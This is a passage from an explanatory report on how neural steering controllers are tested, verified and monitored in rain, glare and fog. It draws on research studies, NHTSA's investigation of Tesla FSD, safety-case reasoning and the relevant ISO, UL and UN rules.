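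Averaging over about 16 metres, the distance the car covers in 1.85 seconds, would match the formula better but would require images spaced much less than 14 metres apart.

The method is still a test on recorded images, because all of the images come from fixed positions, but it covers every blend instead of a few. A certificate bounds the average steering bias over those positions, but not the path of the vehicle.

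### Verifying the path of a vehicle

Closed-loop verification bounds the vehicle's path. It starts with a set of possible positions and bounds the sensor readings the vehicle could receive there, then the steering commands those readings could produce, and then the next set of positions. It repeats this for every step. If none of the sets touches a wall, no path from the starting set does either. Each step carries over the overestimate from the one before, so the sets tend to grow until they are too wide to prove anything.

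Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried this with a 1:10-scale racing car that a neural network steers using a laser scanner. They aimed to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls of a hallway for seven seconds, including one right-angle turn, from anywhere in a starting range 20 centimetres wide. To keep the sets small, they divided that range into slices of half a centimetre or less. For controllers that used 21 laser rays, each slice took about one to six hours on average to verify. The method could handle at most about 40 rays, out of 1,081 in a full scan. The computation grows exponentially with the number of rays, because each ray might hit one wall or another and the tool has to follow every possibility.

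They then drove the 12 controllers that used 21 rays, ten times each, in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Reflective surfaces there can make a wall look like open space to the scanner, so they did one set of runs with most of these surfaces covered. Adding up their results by how hard each controller was to verify gives these totals:

| Verification result | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
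|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified only with 0.2 cm slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Verified controllers crashed in 10% of runs in the covered hallway and 36% in the unmodified one, where one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. The proofs assumed that every ray measures the distance to a wall, so these crashes do not contradict them. In the covered hallway, the two controllers that Ivanov and colleagues could not verify did just as well as the verified ones, although the researchers describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. In the unmodified hallway, the controllers that were easiest to verify did best, perhaps because a network that reacts smoothly to its input is both easier to analyse and less sensitive to a few bad rays.

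Cameras are harder to handle than laser scanners, because no simple formula gives the image a camera will record from a given position. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the image, and verify the controller together with that network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied the method to emergency braking in CARLA, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and for each cell tried either to prove that the car always stops in time or to find a case in which it doesn't.

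| Images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved. Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe whatever the network did, because by the study's braking figures, the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting combinations even under full braking from the start.

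Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold for the image model, not the camera. The greyscale result is complete, but it depends on an older image model that scores only 0.45 for structural similarity to the simulator's frames, where 1 means identical. That model also varies its images using random numbers with no direct physical meaning, so the proof does not correspond to a stated range of weather. The newer colour model scores 0.82, and its inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting.

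More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In a separate comparison on the colour images, the researchers spent about ten GPU-hours on each of several distance-estimating networks. They verified 120 cells with a simple network, but only ten with a larger one that estimated distances more than twice as accurately. Developers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate controller.

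*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) also combines an image model with a driving controller, but it verifies properties of the controller's output, such as whether it steers left for every generated image of a left turn, rather than the vehicle's path. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) is closer to the two-stage test because it includes lane following with a physical vehicle. Its guarantees are partly probabilistic.

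Verification can establish more when the controller receives a few measured quantities instead of an image. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) examines a network that controls a car's speed on a simulated highway. The network had completed 1,000 simulations without a crash, which puts its failure rate below 0.3% by the zero-failure formula. The verifier then found 14,917 regions of situations in which the network's choice was not provably safe, and simulations starting from those regions produced 538 crashes. The first 1,000 simulations had produced none because the other cars hardly ever braked. When the researchers made them brake more often, the same network crashed in 99.6% of runs.

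Some of the later counterexamples exposed errors in the simulator instead. A retrained network still crashed in situations where the proof implied that braking would have prevented the crash. In a few of these situations, the simulated car crashed even when it braked, which Prebet and colleagues attribute to the simulator's coarse time steps.

They also tried a different protection, a small program that checks each command against the proved safety conditions and substitutes a safe command if necessary. With this monitor, the network that had crashed in 99.6% of runs did not crash at all. However, the monitor needs the positions and speeds of both cars, which a steering network that receives only camera images does not measure.

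## Evidence from production cars in rain, glare and fog

Cars on sale already steer themselves in rain, glare and fog, and some of them leave their lane or hit something. Their record can help researchers check whether they are injecting the right conditions and counting the right failures. It is weaker evidence about neural steering controllers, because many of these cars use a neural network for only part of the task.

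### What the network does in each car

Ordinary lane-keeping assistance typically uses a camera behind the windscreen to find the lane markings, and conventional control code turns the wheel. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many existing cars, a neural network does more than find lane markings. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) explains that the network outputs a path for the car and an estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Conventional controllers then work out the steering, throttle and braking.

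Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise, is the production system closest to a neural steering controller. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024, and Tesla has described FSD from that version on as a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Earlier versions relied more on hand-written code.

Because of these differences, lane departures that look the same from outside the car can have different causes. A lane-keeping system may stop steering when it can no longer detect the lane markings, whereas a steering network returns a command for any image.

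### Water on the windscreen

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver assistance on a closed course while spraying water onto the windscreen. Its partner was the research centre of the Automobile Club of Southern California, according to The Truth About Cars' *Rain or Shine* (2021). Automotive Testing Technology International reports that a high-pressure pump sent water from a tank in the cargo area to a nozzle aimed at the windscreen. AAA tested several car models and set the spray to imitate moderate to heavy rain.

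With the spray on, cars using lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs, according to an AAA release republished in AAA Western and Central New York's *Rained Out*. In a separate test of automatic emergency braking, cars hit a stationary target vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

The spray is a physical version of the perturbations that researchers add in software. The water, glass and camera are real, and no program delays the images. The road stayed dry, according to RK Motors' *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*, so a loss of grip cannot explain the failures. But the spray did not fill the air in front of the car, as real rain does, or make the road surface reflective, which can hide the markings.

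A dry baseline for the 69% comes from the blog of RK Motors, a car dealer, which reports that the cars crossed the lane markings 37% of the time in ideal conditions. A dealer's blog is a weak source, but if the figure is right, the cars as a group would have failed the first stage of a two-stage test. The dry failure rate would also be more than half of the failure rate in the spray. The water would have added the other 32 percentage points, which is about half of the runs that would have stayed in lane on a dry windscreen.

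AAA pooled the results from its cars, so the 69% failure rate could mean that each car failed about two runs in three, or that some nearly always failed and others seldom did. The test also provides little evidence about cars designed since 2021.

AAA stamped a mixture of insects, dirt and water onto the windscreen, which made only minor differences and did not reduce overall performance. But mud caused the original steering network in the research Volkswagen to fail, perhaps because the amount and position of the dirt differed.

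### Virtual weather around a physical car

In 2024, Beck and colleagues tested openpilot on a 2019 Toyota RAV4 standing on rollers that let it accelerate, brake and steer in place. The CARLA simulator rendered the road, and a laptop fed the images to openpilot, which sent commands to the real car. The car's measured wheel speeds and steering angle then set the position of its virtual copy for the next image. The researchers switched off the radar that openpilot normally uses, so it had only the images.

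The tests varied the weather, the light and the vehicle ahead, which was either a black Tesla or an ambulance. The main conditions were a clear sunset, night with headlights, low sun straight ahead, and CARLA's heaviest rain with a little fog. The virtual rain did not affect grip.

In 24 runs, openpilot followed a vehicle moving at 30 mph. It generally stayed at least as close to the lane centre as a human driver using the same equipment, although glare made it deviate more. In the other 45 runs, it accelerated towards a stationary vehicle 125 metres ahead, with a set speed of 30 mph. Many of these runs ended in a collision or near-collision.

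The order of the conditions was unexpected. Night was the worst condition with the black car, and the RAV4 hit the car. Low sun gave the largest safety margin with both vehicles. With the black car, even heavy rain was safer than a clear sunset.

Openpilot's distance estimates explain much of this pattern. Beck and colleagues divided each estimate by the true distance, so a ratio above 1 means the network overestimated the distance. Across the 45 stopping runs, the average ratio correlated with the smallest time to collision at −0.89. Glare lowered the estimates, so the car braked earlier. Lower estimates help when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, but they could cause needless braking elsewhere. The researchers could not explain why glare had this effect.

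They also moved the virtual car along paths recorded from earlier runs and collected openpilot's outputs without letting it drive. The average ratio for each condition still had a correlation of −0.90 with the average safety margin on the physical car. This is much stronger than the offline correlations reported earlier for steering networks, which may be partly because the estimated distance to an obstacle directly affects when the car brakes. Averaging over runs also removes random variation, which tends to raise a correlation. With only nine combinations of condition and vehicle, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to −0.98.

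The fixed path made it easy to examine many more conditions. In 95 runs with increasing fog, the estimates hardly changed until the fog reached about 40% of CARLA's maximum, then grew steadily worse. Beck and colleagues predict collisions above about 60%, but they did not test the physical car in those conditions. In another 333 runs with the sun in different positions, openpilot did badly with the sun behind and to the right, apparently because roadside pillars cast shadows. A list of bad weather would not have included this condition, or the wing shadow in the taxiing study.

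The experiment also shows that a simulated car can give false confidence. When openpilot drove a fully simulated car through the same stopping tests, the results showed little danger. Both setups used images from CARLA, so the difference probably came from how the two cars responded to commands. In the small-car study by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, the images caused the mismatch instead.

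Each combination had only three or five runs, and the openpilot version is now old. Its network is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which of these conditions were in its training data. The black car at night may have been hard to detect partly because of how CARLA draws it.

### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's FSD in poor visibility since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD switched on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

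On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents that may be related. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel will consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

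NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in July, then postponed the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

In 2024 the agency asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The engineering analysis now focuses on a suspected defect in FSD's "degradation detection system", the software that should detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

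In the crashes it has reviewed, NHTSA found that this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. A safety defect in the whole fleet remains an allegation, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter, refers to it as the "alleged defect". Tesla's analysis is that a later software update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them.

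The crashes did not all involve the same driving software either. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and the fatal crash, in November 2023, happened before the general release of version 12. The July letter asks which version each car was running. Until those answers are public, the nine crashes cannot all be counted as failures of an end-to-end network.

### Do the tests inject the right conditions?

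Fog and glare are standard in perturbation libraries, so researchers and NHTSA are largely concerned with the same conditions. Dust is less common in the research, though Baresi and colleagues included a generated dust storm. Rain is harder to compare because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can clear, such as general rain, which wipers can clear. NHTSA's crash count is therefore not evidence that FSD copes well with rain.

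Production cars differ from tested steering controllers more in how they fail than in the conditions they face. Most tests of steering controllers count lane departures. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car can hold its lane in fog and still hit the vehicle ahead, but a test that counts only lane departures on an empty track would pass it.

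The timing of the poor visibility may also differ. The cars in the first four reports had driven into an area of poor visibility, whereas a perturbation test usually applies fog for the whole run. Starting the fog halfway round a bend, with a stationary vehicle beyond it, would imitate the reported conditions more closely and need little extra software.

Crashes on public roads also involve a driver, whom most of the research leaves out. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they had to intervene. In its July letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency also questions public claims about the conditions in which FSD works, such as Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Buyers who believe such claims will use FSD in conditions where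 it may not be able to see.

### What a crash count leaves out

Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. The rate would be one crash every 1.1 million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, or one every 111 million if it were a billion. According to a Tesla post quoted in the July letter, the global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year, but that includes cars with FSD switched off and every kind of weather. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for a breakdown by visibility, so even a full answer would leave the crash rate in fog unknown.

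The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that the worst crashes may go unrecorded because they can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Reports can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash in June 2024.

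It can be unclear whether the system was even on. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that they had not independently confirmed this. The definition in NHTSA's July letter includes any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, so the driver may have already taken over.

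Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out the same problem with redacted federal crash records.

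Crash reports also miss failures that drivers correct. If FSD drifts out of its lane in fog and the driver steers back, there is no crash to report, though a track test would count the drift as a failure. The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how often the steering goes wrong, because it depends just as much on how often drivers notice in time.

The crashes also don't show whether fog or glare was an unseen condition for FSD. The July letter asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to develop two versions of its visibility-detection software. The answer could show whether the detector had too few examples to learn from, but not what the driving network was trained on.

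A crash has no nominal run to compare it with. A car that hits a stationary vehicle in glare might have hit it on a clear day too. Tesla could test this by driving the same version of FSD past a dummy vehicle at the same place in clear conditions, then repeating the run in similar glare. NHTSA has asked for less direct evidence, the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much warning distance FSD loses in each condition, but not whether the loss caused any of the nine crashes.

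## How the results enter a safety case

Manufacturers have to argue that a car will be safe enough before they sell it, so they cannot wait for crash records. They usually make this argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a top claim, sub-claims that together should imply the top claim, and evidence for each sub-claim.

### A small safety case for lane keeping

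Suppose that a neural steering controller keeps a car in its lane on one highway, by day, in any weather but snow. The top claim might be that the car leaves its lane without warning no more than once in 10,000 hours of driving. (The figure is invented. A real case would have to justify it from the harm that a departure can do.)

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What the two-stage test supplies |
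|---|---|---|
| In nominal conditions, the car almost never leaves its lane | At least 30,000 clean and varied hours with the final version of the network | A few clean laps |
| The car stays in its lane in a list of unseen conditions | Driving tests at several strengths, and evidence that each perturbation resembles the real condition | The driving tests |
| Conditions missing from the list are rare, or the car copes with nearly all of them | Records of how often drivers meet new conditions and what happens then | Nothing direct |
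| When the car can't cope, it warns the driver in time | Detection and false-alarm rates, and trials of the handover | Detection rates in the injected conditions |

The zero-failure bound gives a figure of 30,000 hours, but even that would be too few. All the sub-claims share an allowance of one departure in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 failure-free hours, nominal driving might still use up the whole allowance, leaving none for fog.

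Perturbation results are evidence mainly about the listed conditions, where a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If the real car leaves its lane in injected fog, the developers must retrain the network, exclude fog from the operational design domain or show that the injected fog was unrealistic. A pass supports the sub-claim only under the assumptions that the perturbation affects the network as real fog does, that the car would also pass at untested strengths, and that nobody has retrained the network since. If the pass came from a simulator, the developers must also argue that it carries over to the car. In the small-car study, 25 of 86 simulator passes did not carry over.

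### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A network that steers out of its lane in fog may have no broken part. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, the kind that remains, as Ghalan and colleagues describe it, when nothing has malfunctioned. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

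- known and safe
- known and unsafe
- unknown and unsafe
- unknown and safe

(The standard uses "hazardous" where this list has "unsafe".) Developers have to reduce the two unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Here, "unseen" means missing from the network's training data, and "unknown" means missing from the developers' analysis. When a test injects fog, the developers already know about fog but not whether it is safe. A failure makes fog a known unsafe scenario. Retraining can then make it a known safe one, if new tests confirm the repair, and narrowing the declared domain can remove it from the safety case.

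Moving a condition to "known and safe" after a pass is riskier. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a Volkswagen that passed with synthetic raindrops but failed with real ones. The safety case would be more accurate if it recorded only what the car passed, in this case one run with one raindrop filter at level 5.

Some tests find unknown hazards. A search and a sweep through the hours of the day led researchers to two that nobody had listed, the gaps between the painted dashes of a taxiway and the shadow of the aircraft's own wing. But the number of hazards found is a poor guide to the number left, because a team that finds 20 may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

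### Why a library of perturbations gives no failure rate

The top claim is about departures per hour of driving. To get from test results to that number, the developers need

departures per hour = Σ (share of hours spent in condition c) × (departures per hour in condition c)

with one term for each condition. Perturbation tests can supply at most the second factor. The first depends on where and when people drive, and no test of the controller can reveal it.

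Here is an invented controller on two highways:

| Condition | Departures per hour in it | Share of hours, coastal highway | Share of hours, inland highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 0.2 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Heavy rain | 0.01 | 4% | 1% |
| Clear | 0.00002 | 94.5% | 98.48% |

The same controller leaves its lane about once in 375 hours on the coastal highway and once in 2,440 hours on the inland one. Fog causes three-quarters of the departures on the coast, but low sun causes most of them inland, so developers would have different priorities for each highway. A simple average over the three difficult conditions gives one departure in about 12 hours, which doesn't match the rate on either highway.

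The failure rate for a single condition also depends on how its severity levels are weighted. In the 2025 simulator benchmark, DAVE-2 failed 46% of its runs in synthetic fog when all five levels counted equally. If nine in ten foggy trips were at levels 1 and 2, where it never failed, and the rest were spread evenly over levels 3 to 5, the failure rate would be about 8%.

Nobody can check that supposition because weather stations record visibility in metres, not intensity levels. Developers who want a failure rate must first calibrate the perturbations. For some faults, such as a scratched lens, they would need repair records instead of weather data. Zigzag lines across the image should get a weight close to zero.

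### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Even with perfect weights, the sum leaves out conditions that are on nobody's list. The Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of how common they are. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea from his wartime colleague Alan Turing. If N₁ of N observations belong to types that occur only once in the record, the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is about

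N₁ / N

Suppose test drivers log 10,000 hours and assign each hour to one condition type. In 40 of those hours, the type appears nowhere else in the log. An estimated 40/10,000, or about 0.4%, of future hours will have a type not yet in the log.

Of the 10,000 hours in the log, 40 are of a type that appears in no other hour. Each of those would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next hour is in much the same position as an hour taken out of the log, so the chance that it will be of a new type is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%.

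The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Future hours come from the same mix of roads, seasons and cameras as the logged ones. A winter on another highway would break this assumption.
- The hours are independent. If a rare dust storm lasts three hours, its type appears three times and no longer counts towards N₁, so clustering makes the estimate too low.
- The drivers apply one fixed set of distinctions. If "rain" is a single type, there will be few surprises, but if every combination of rain, sun angle and worn paint is its own type, there will be many.
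- Someone notices the condition. A reflection that confuses the network but looks ordinary to the driver never enters the log as a separate type.

Chance also affects the count. A log of the same length could easily have contained 30 or 50 such hours, giving an estimate of 0.3% or 0.5%.

The safety case depends on what the car does in those hours. If 0.4% of hours bring a new type of condition, and the car leaves its lane in more than one in 40 of them, new types alone cause more than one departure per 10,000 hours. Most new types will probably be harmless, but some may resemble the mud, glare, rain and wet ground in which the Volkswagen's original network failed 11 of 12 runs. Meeting the top claim would require a controller that is reliable even in conditions its makers never considered, or a way to recognise those conditions in time.

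### Alarms for untested conditions

A runtime monitor is software that watches the controller's inputs or internal signals while the car drives and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. The driver or a simpler program can then take over. In principle, a monitor that detects anything unfamiliar needs no list of conditions, so it is the natural way to handle conditions that the tests did not cover.

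SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented in 2020, is an early example for steering networks. It works as follows:

1. The developers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on images from nominal driving. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. They measure the rebuilding error e on nominal images and fit a probability distribution to the results.
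3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, such as 5%, and set the threshold θ so that P(e > θ) = ε in nominal driving.
4. They inject conditions such as fog, rain, snow and darkness in a simulator, and count how many of the car's failures an alarm preceded.

SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds in advance. The method's main attraction is that setting the threshold required no examples of failure. But the chosen false-alarm rate, ε, applies only while the road looks like the recordings of normal driving. Something new but harmless, such as fresh roadworks, may also push the reconstruction error over the threshold.

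*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the trade-off between these goals for four driving models that plan a path. At one false alarm every two minutes, its monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, meaning stretches in which the planned path would have hit something. Detecting 71% to 84% required a false alarm every 30 seconds.

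At the lower of those rates, our example car would raise 300,000 false alarms in 10,000 hours, the period in which the top claim allows one departure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the four planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than would be acceptable in any product. The researchers also used only 50 minutes of recorded driving, which is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. They say their figures do not establish that the monitor is ready for use.

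In simulation, *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) improved recall, the share of dangerous frames that a monitor flags, by up to 37.8 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 5%. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds in advance. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds to react, but a driver who was looking elsewhere needs longer, which leaves little margin. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-positive rate flags one harmless frame every second on average, although neighbouring flagged frames would often merge into a single alarm.

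Unfamiliarity may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several monitors for VAD, one of the path-planning models mentioned earlier, by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A monitor based on how unusual the camera image was scored 0.500, no better than chance. Monitors trained on examples of failure did much better, but largely because they distinguished turning from driving straight. For one kind of failure, using only whether the car had been told to turn gave 0.795. The audit used ordinary recorded driving, so an image-based monitor might do better in thick fog, but the result suggests that many failures occur in scenes that look normal.

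A monitor's alarm must also lead to a successful rescue. *Dual Stress* (2026), which concerns navigation rather than camera steering, replayed 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and this prevented 82 of them. The researchers had not yet tried the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing. They also fixed every threshold on nominal data and then tested eleven deviations, including delays, noise and lost sensor readings. Under the two heaviest sensor corruptions, the monitor's two warning signals began to catch different hazards instead of mostly the same ones, which is a reason to combine signals.

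All such detection scores depend on which deviations the testers choose. A detection rate of 77% is an average over the injected conditions, so it changes with the mix, as a controller's failure rate does. It provides no direct evidence about conditions that nobody injected, which are the ones the safety case relies on the monitor to detect. The developers tested the monitor on the same list of conditions as the steering, so neither test covers a hazard that the list omits.

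A monitor can miss even a known condition. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's visibility detector missed glare and fog, which its makers almost certainly knew about. Cheng and colleagues address part of the problem by searching for situations that their monitor misjudges and retraining it on them. This reduces only the blind spots that a simulator can reproduce.

Suppose, optimistically, that a monitor detects 54% of failures in entirely new conditions too, and that every warning leads to a safe handover. The example car could then fail in about one new-condition hour in 19, instead of one in 40, and still meet the top claim. The controller would therefore need to handle almost all new conditions without the monitor's help.

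### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards for road vehicles to components based on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers derive requirements for the network and its datasets from what the vehicle must do safely. Their assurance argument must include these requirements and evidence that the data cover the intended conditions, that they have tested and analysed the trained network, and that they will keep checking it in use. Perturbation results can be used in this argument as evidence of robustness, but if the declared domain includes fog, developers who test with it as an unseen condition must also explain why the training set lacked it.

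UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product as a whole. It lists topics that the case must cover, but doesn't require a set mileage or specific tests. For machine learning, the topics include how well the training data represent the operational design domain, whether the test data are independent of the training data, and how the network behaves when its inputs change. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in use to show whether a claim is failing. For the example car, one indicator could be the number of times it touched a lane line in fog without a warning. This would test the claim about listed conditions whenever the car drove in fog.

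Neither document explains how to judge from perturbation results whether a controller is safe. Ghalan and colleagues argue that these standards share a problem because they assume engineers can list what might go wrong, which is hardest to do for the end-to-end networks that drive best.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. The United States, China, the European Union and Japan were among those that voted to establish it on 24 June, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it.

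The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, but it isn't yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take about a month, which does not fit the notice.)

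Manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, with a competent and careful human driver as the standard for comparison. They will also have to show that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria. Comparing the effects of the same perturbations in a simulator and on a car would be useful evidence of the simulator's credibility. If the results matched as poorly as they did for the small car, that would be a reason to limit the claims based on simulation.

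GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records Japan's representative telling the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore include a two-stage test in its evidence, but passing would not in itself earn approval, and much would depend on the assessors' judgement. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed that assessors should be able to request evidence on situations missing from the manufacturer's tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The proposal addresses an obvious weakness of the two-stage test, which is that the people who trained the controller usually also choose the test conditions.

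These rules would not apply to most of the cars discussed so far. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task, from level 3 upwards, where the driver may look away (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Supervised driver assistance comes under UN Regulation No. 171, whose text on EUR-Lex has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulation tools.

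### Can testing be enough?

The case for relying on tests is stronger for lane keeping than for driving in general because the task is narrow. A manufacturer can declare a small domain, divide it by measurable quantities such as visibility and sun angle, and test combinations of them. Ul Haq and colleagues covered every pair of values of 32 attributes with 90 scenarios. If the conditions are weighted using real driving records and new condition types have almost stopped appearing, a tester can give a reasoned estimate of what remains. The UN rules imply that coverage counts as evidence, because regulators are expected to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for coverage of foreseeable conditions.

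Ghalan and colleagues object that any test programme is finite, while a disturbance can vary continuously. They also cite Koopman and Wagner's 2018 argument that whole-vehicle tests alone cannot provide the confidence that deployment needs. A supporter of testing can reasonably answer that gaps between test points are harmless if the controller's behaviour changes only gradually between them. That gradual change needs its own evidence, which a proof can supply for some networks.

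The best reason to combine testing with formal verification is that a certificate can cover every strength of a described condition, including those between the tested strengths. Ghalan and colleagues present the certificate as one part of a safety case rather than a substitute for one. It doesn't help with a condition that nobody has described.

Others argue that the list can be completed only on the road. Real driving supplies the true weights, the true images and the conditions that no one thought of, which is why the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars after sale and report on them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

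The objection to learning from deployment is that other road users bear the risk. The record of Tesla's FSD also suggests that outsiders learn little from deployment alone when crash data are incomplete and nobody reports mileage by visibility. Both problems are smaller if trained drivers supervise the first cars in a narrow domain, and the manufacturer logs every steering correction and widens the domain only after the record supports it. However, this evidence would apply to a car with an attentive driver, so a manufacturer that later wanted to let the driver look away would have to make a new safety case.
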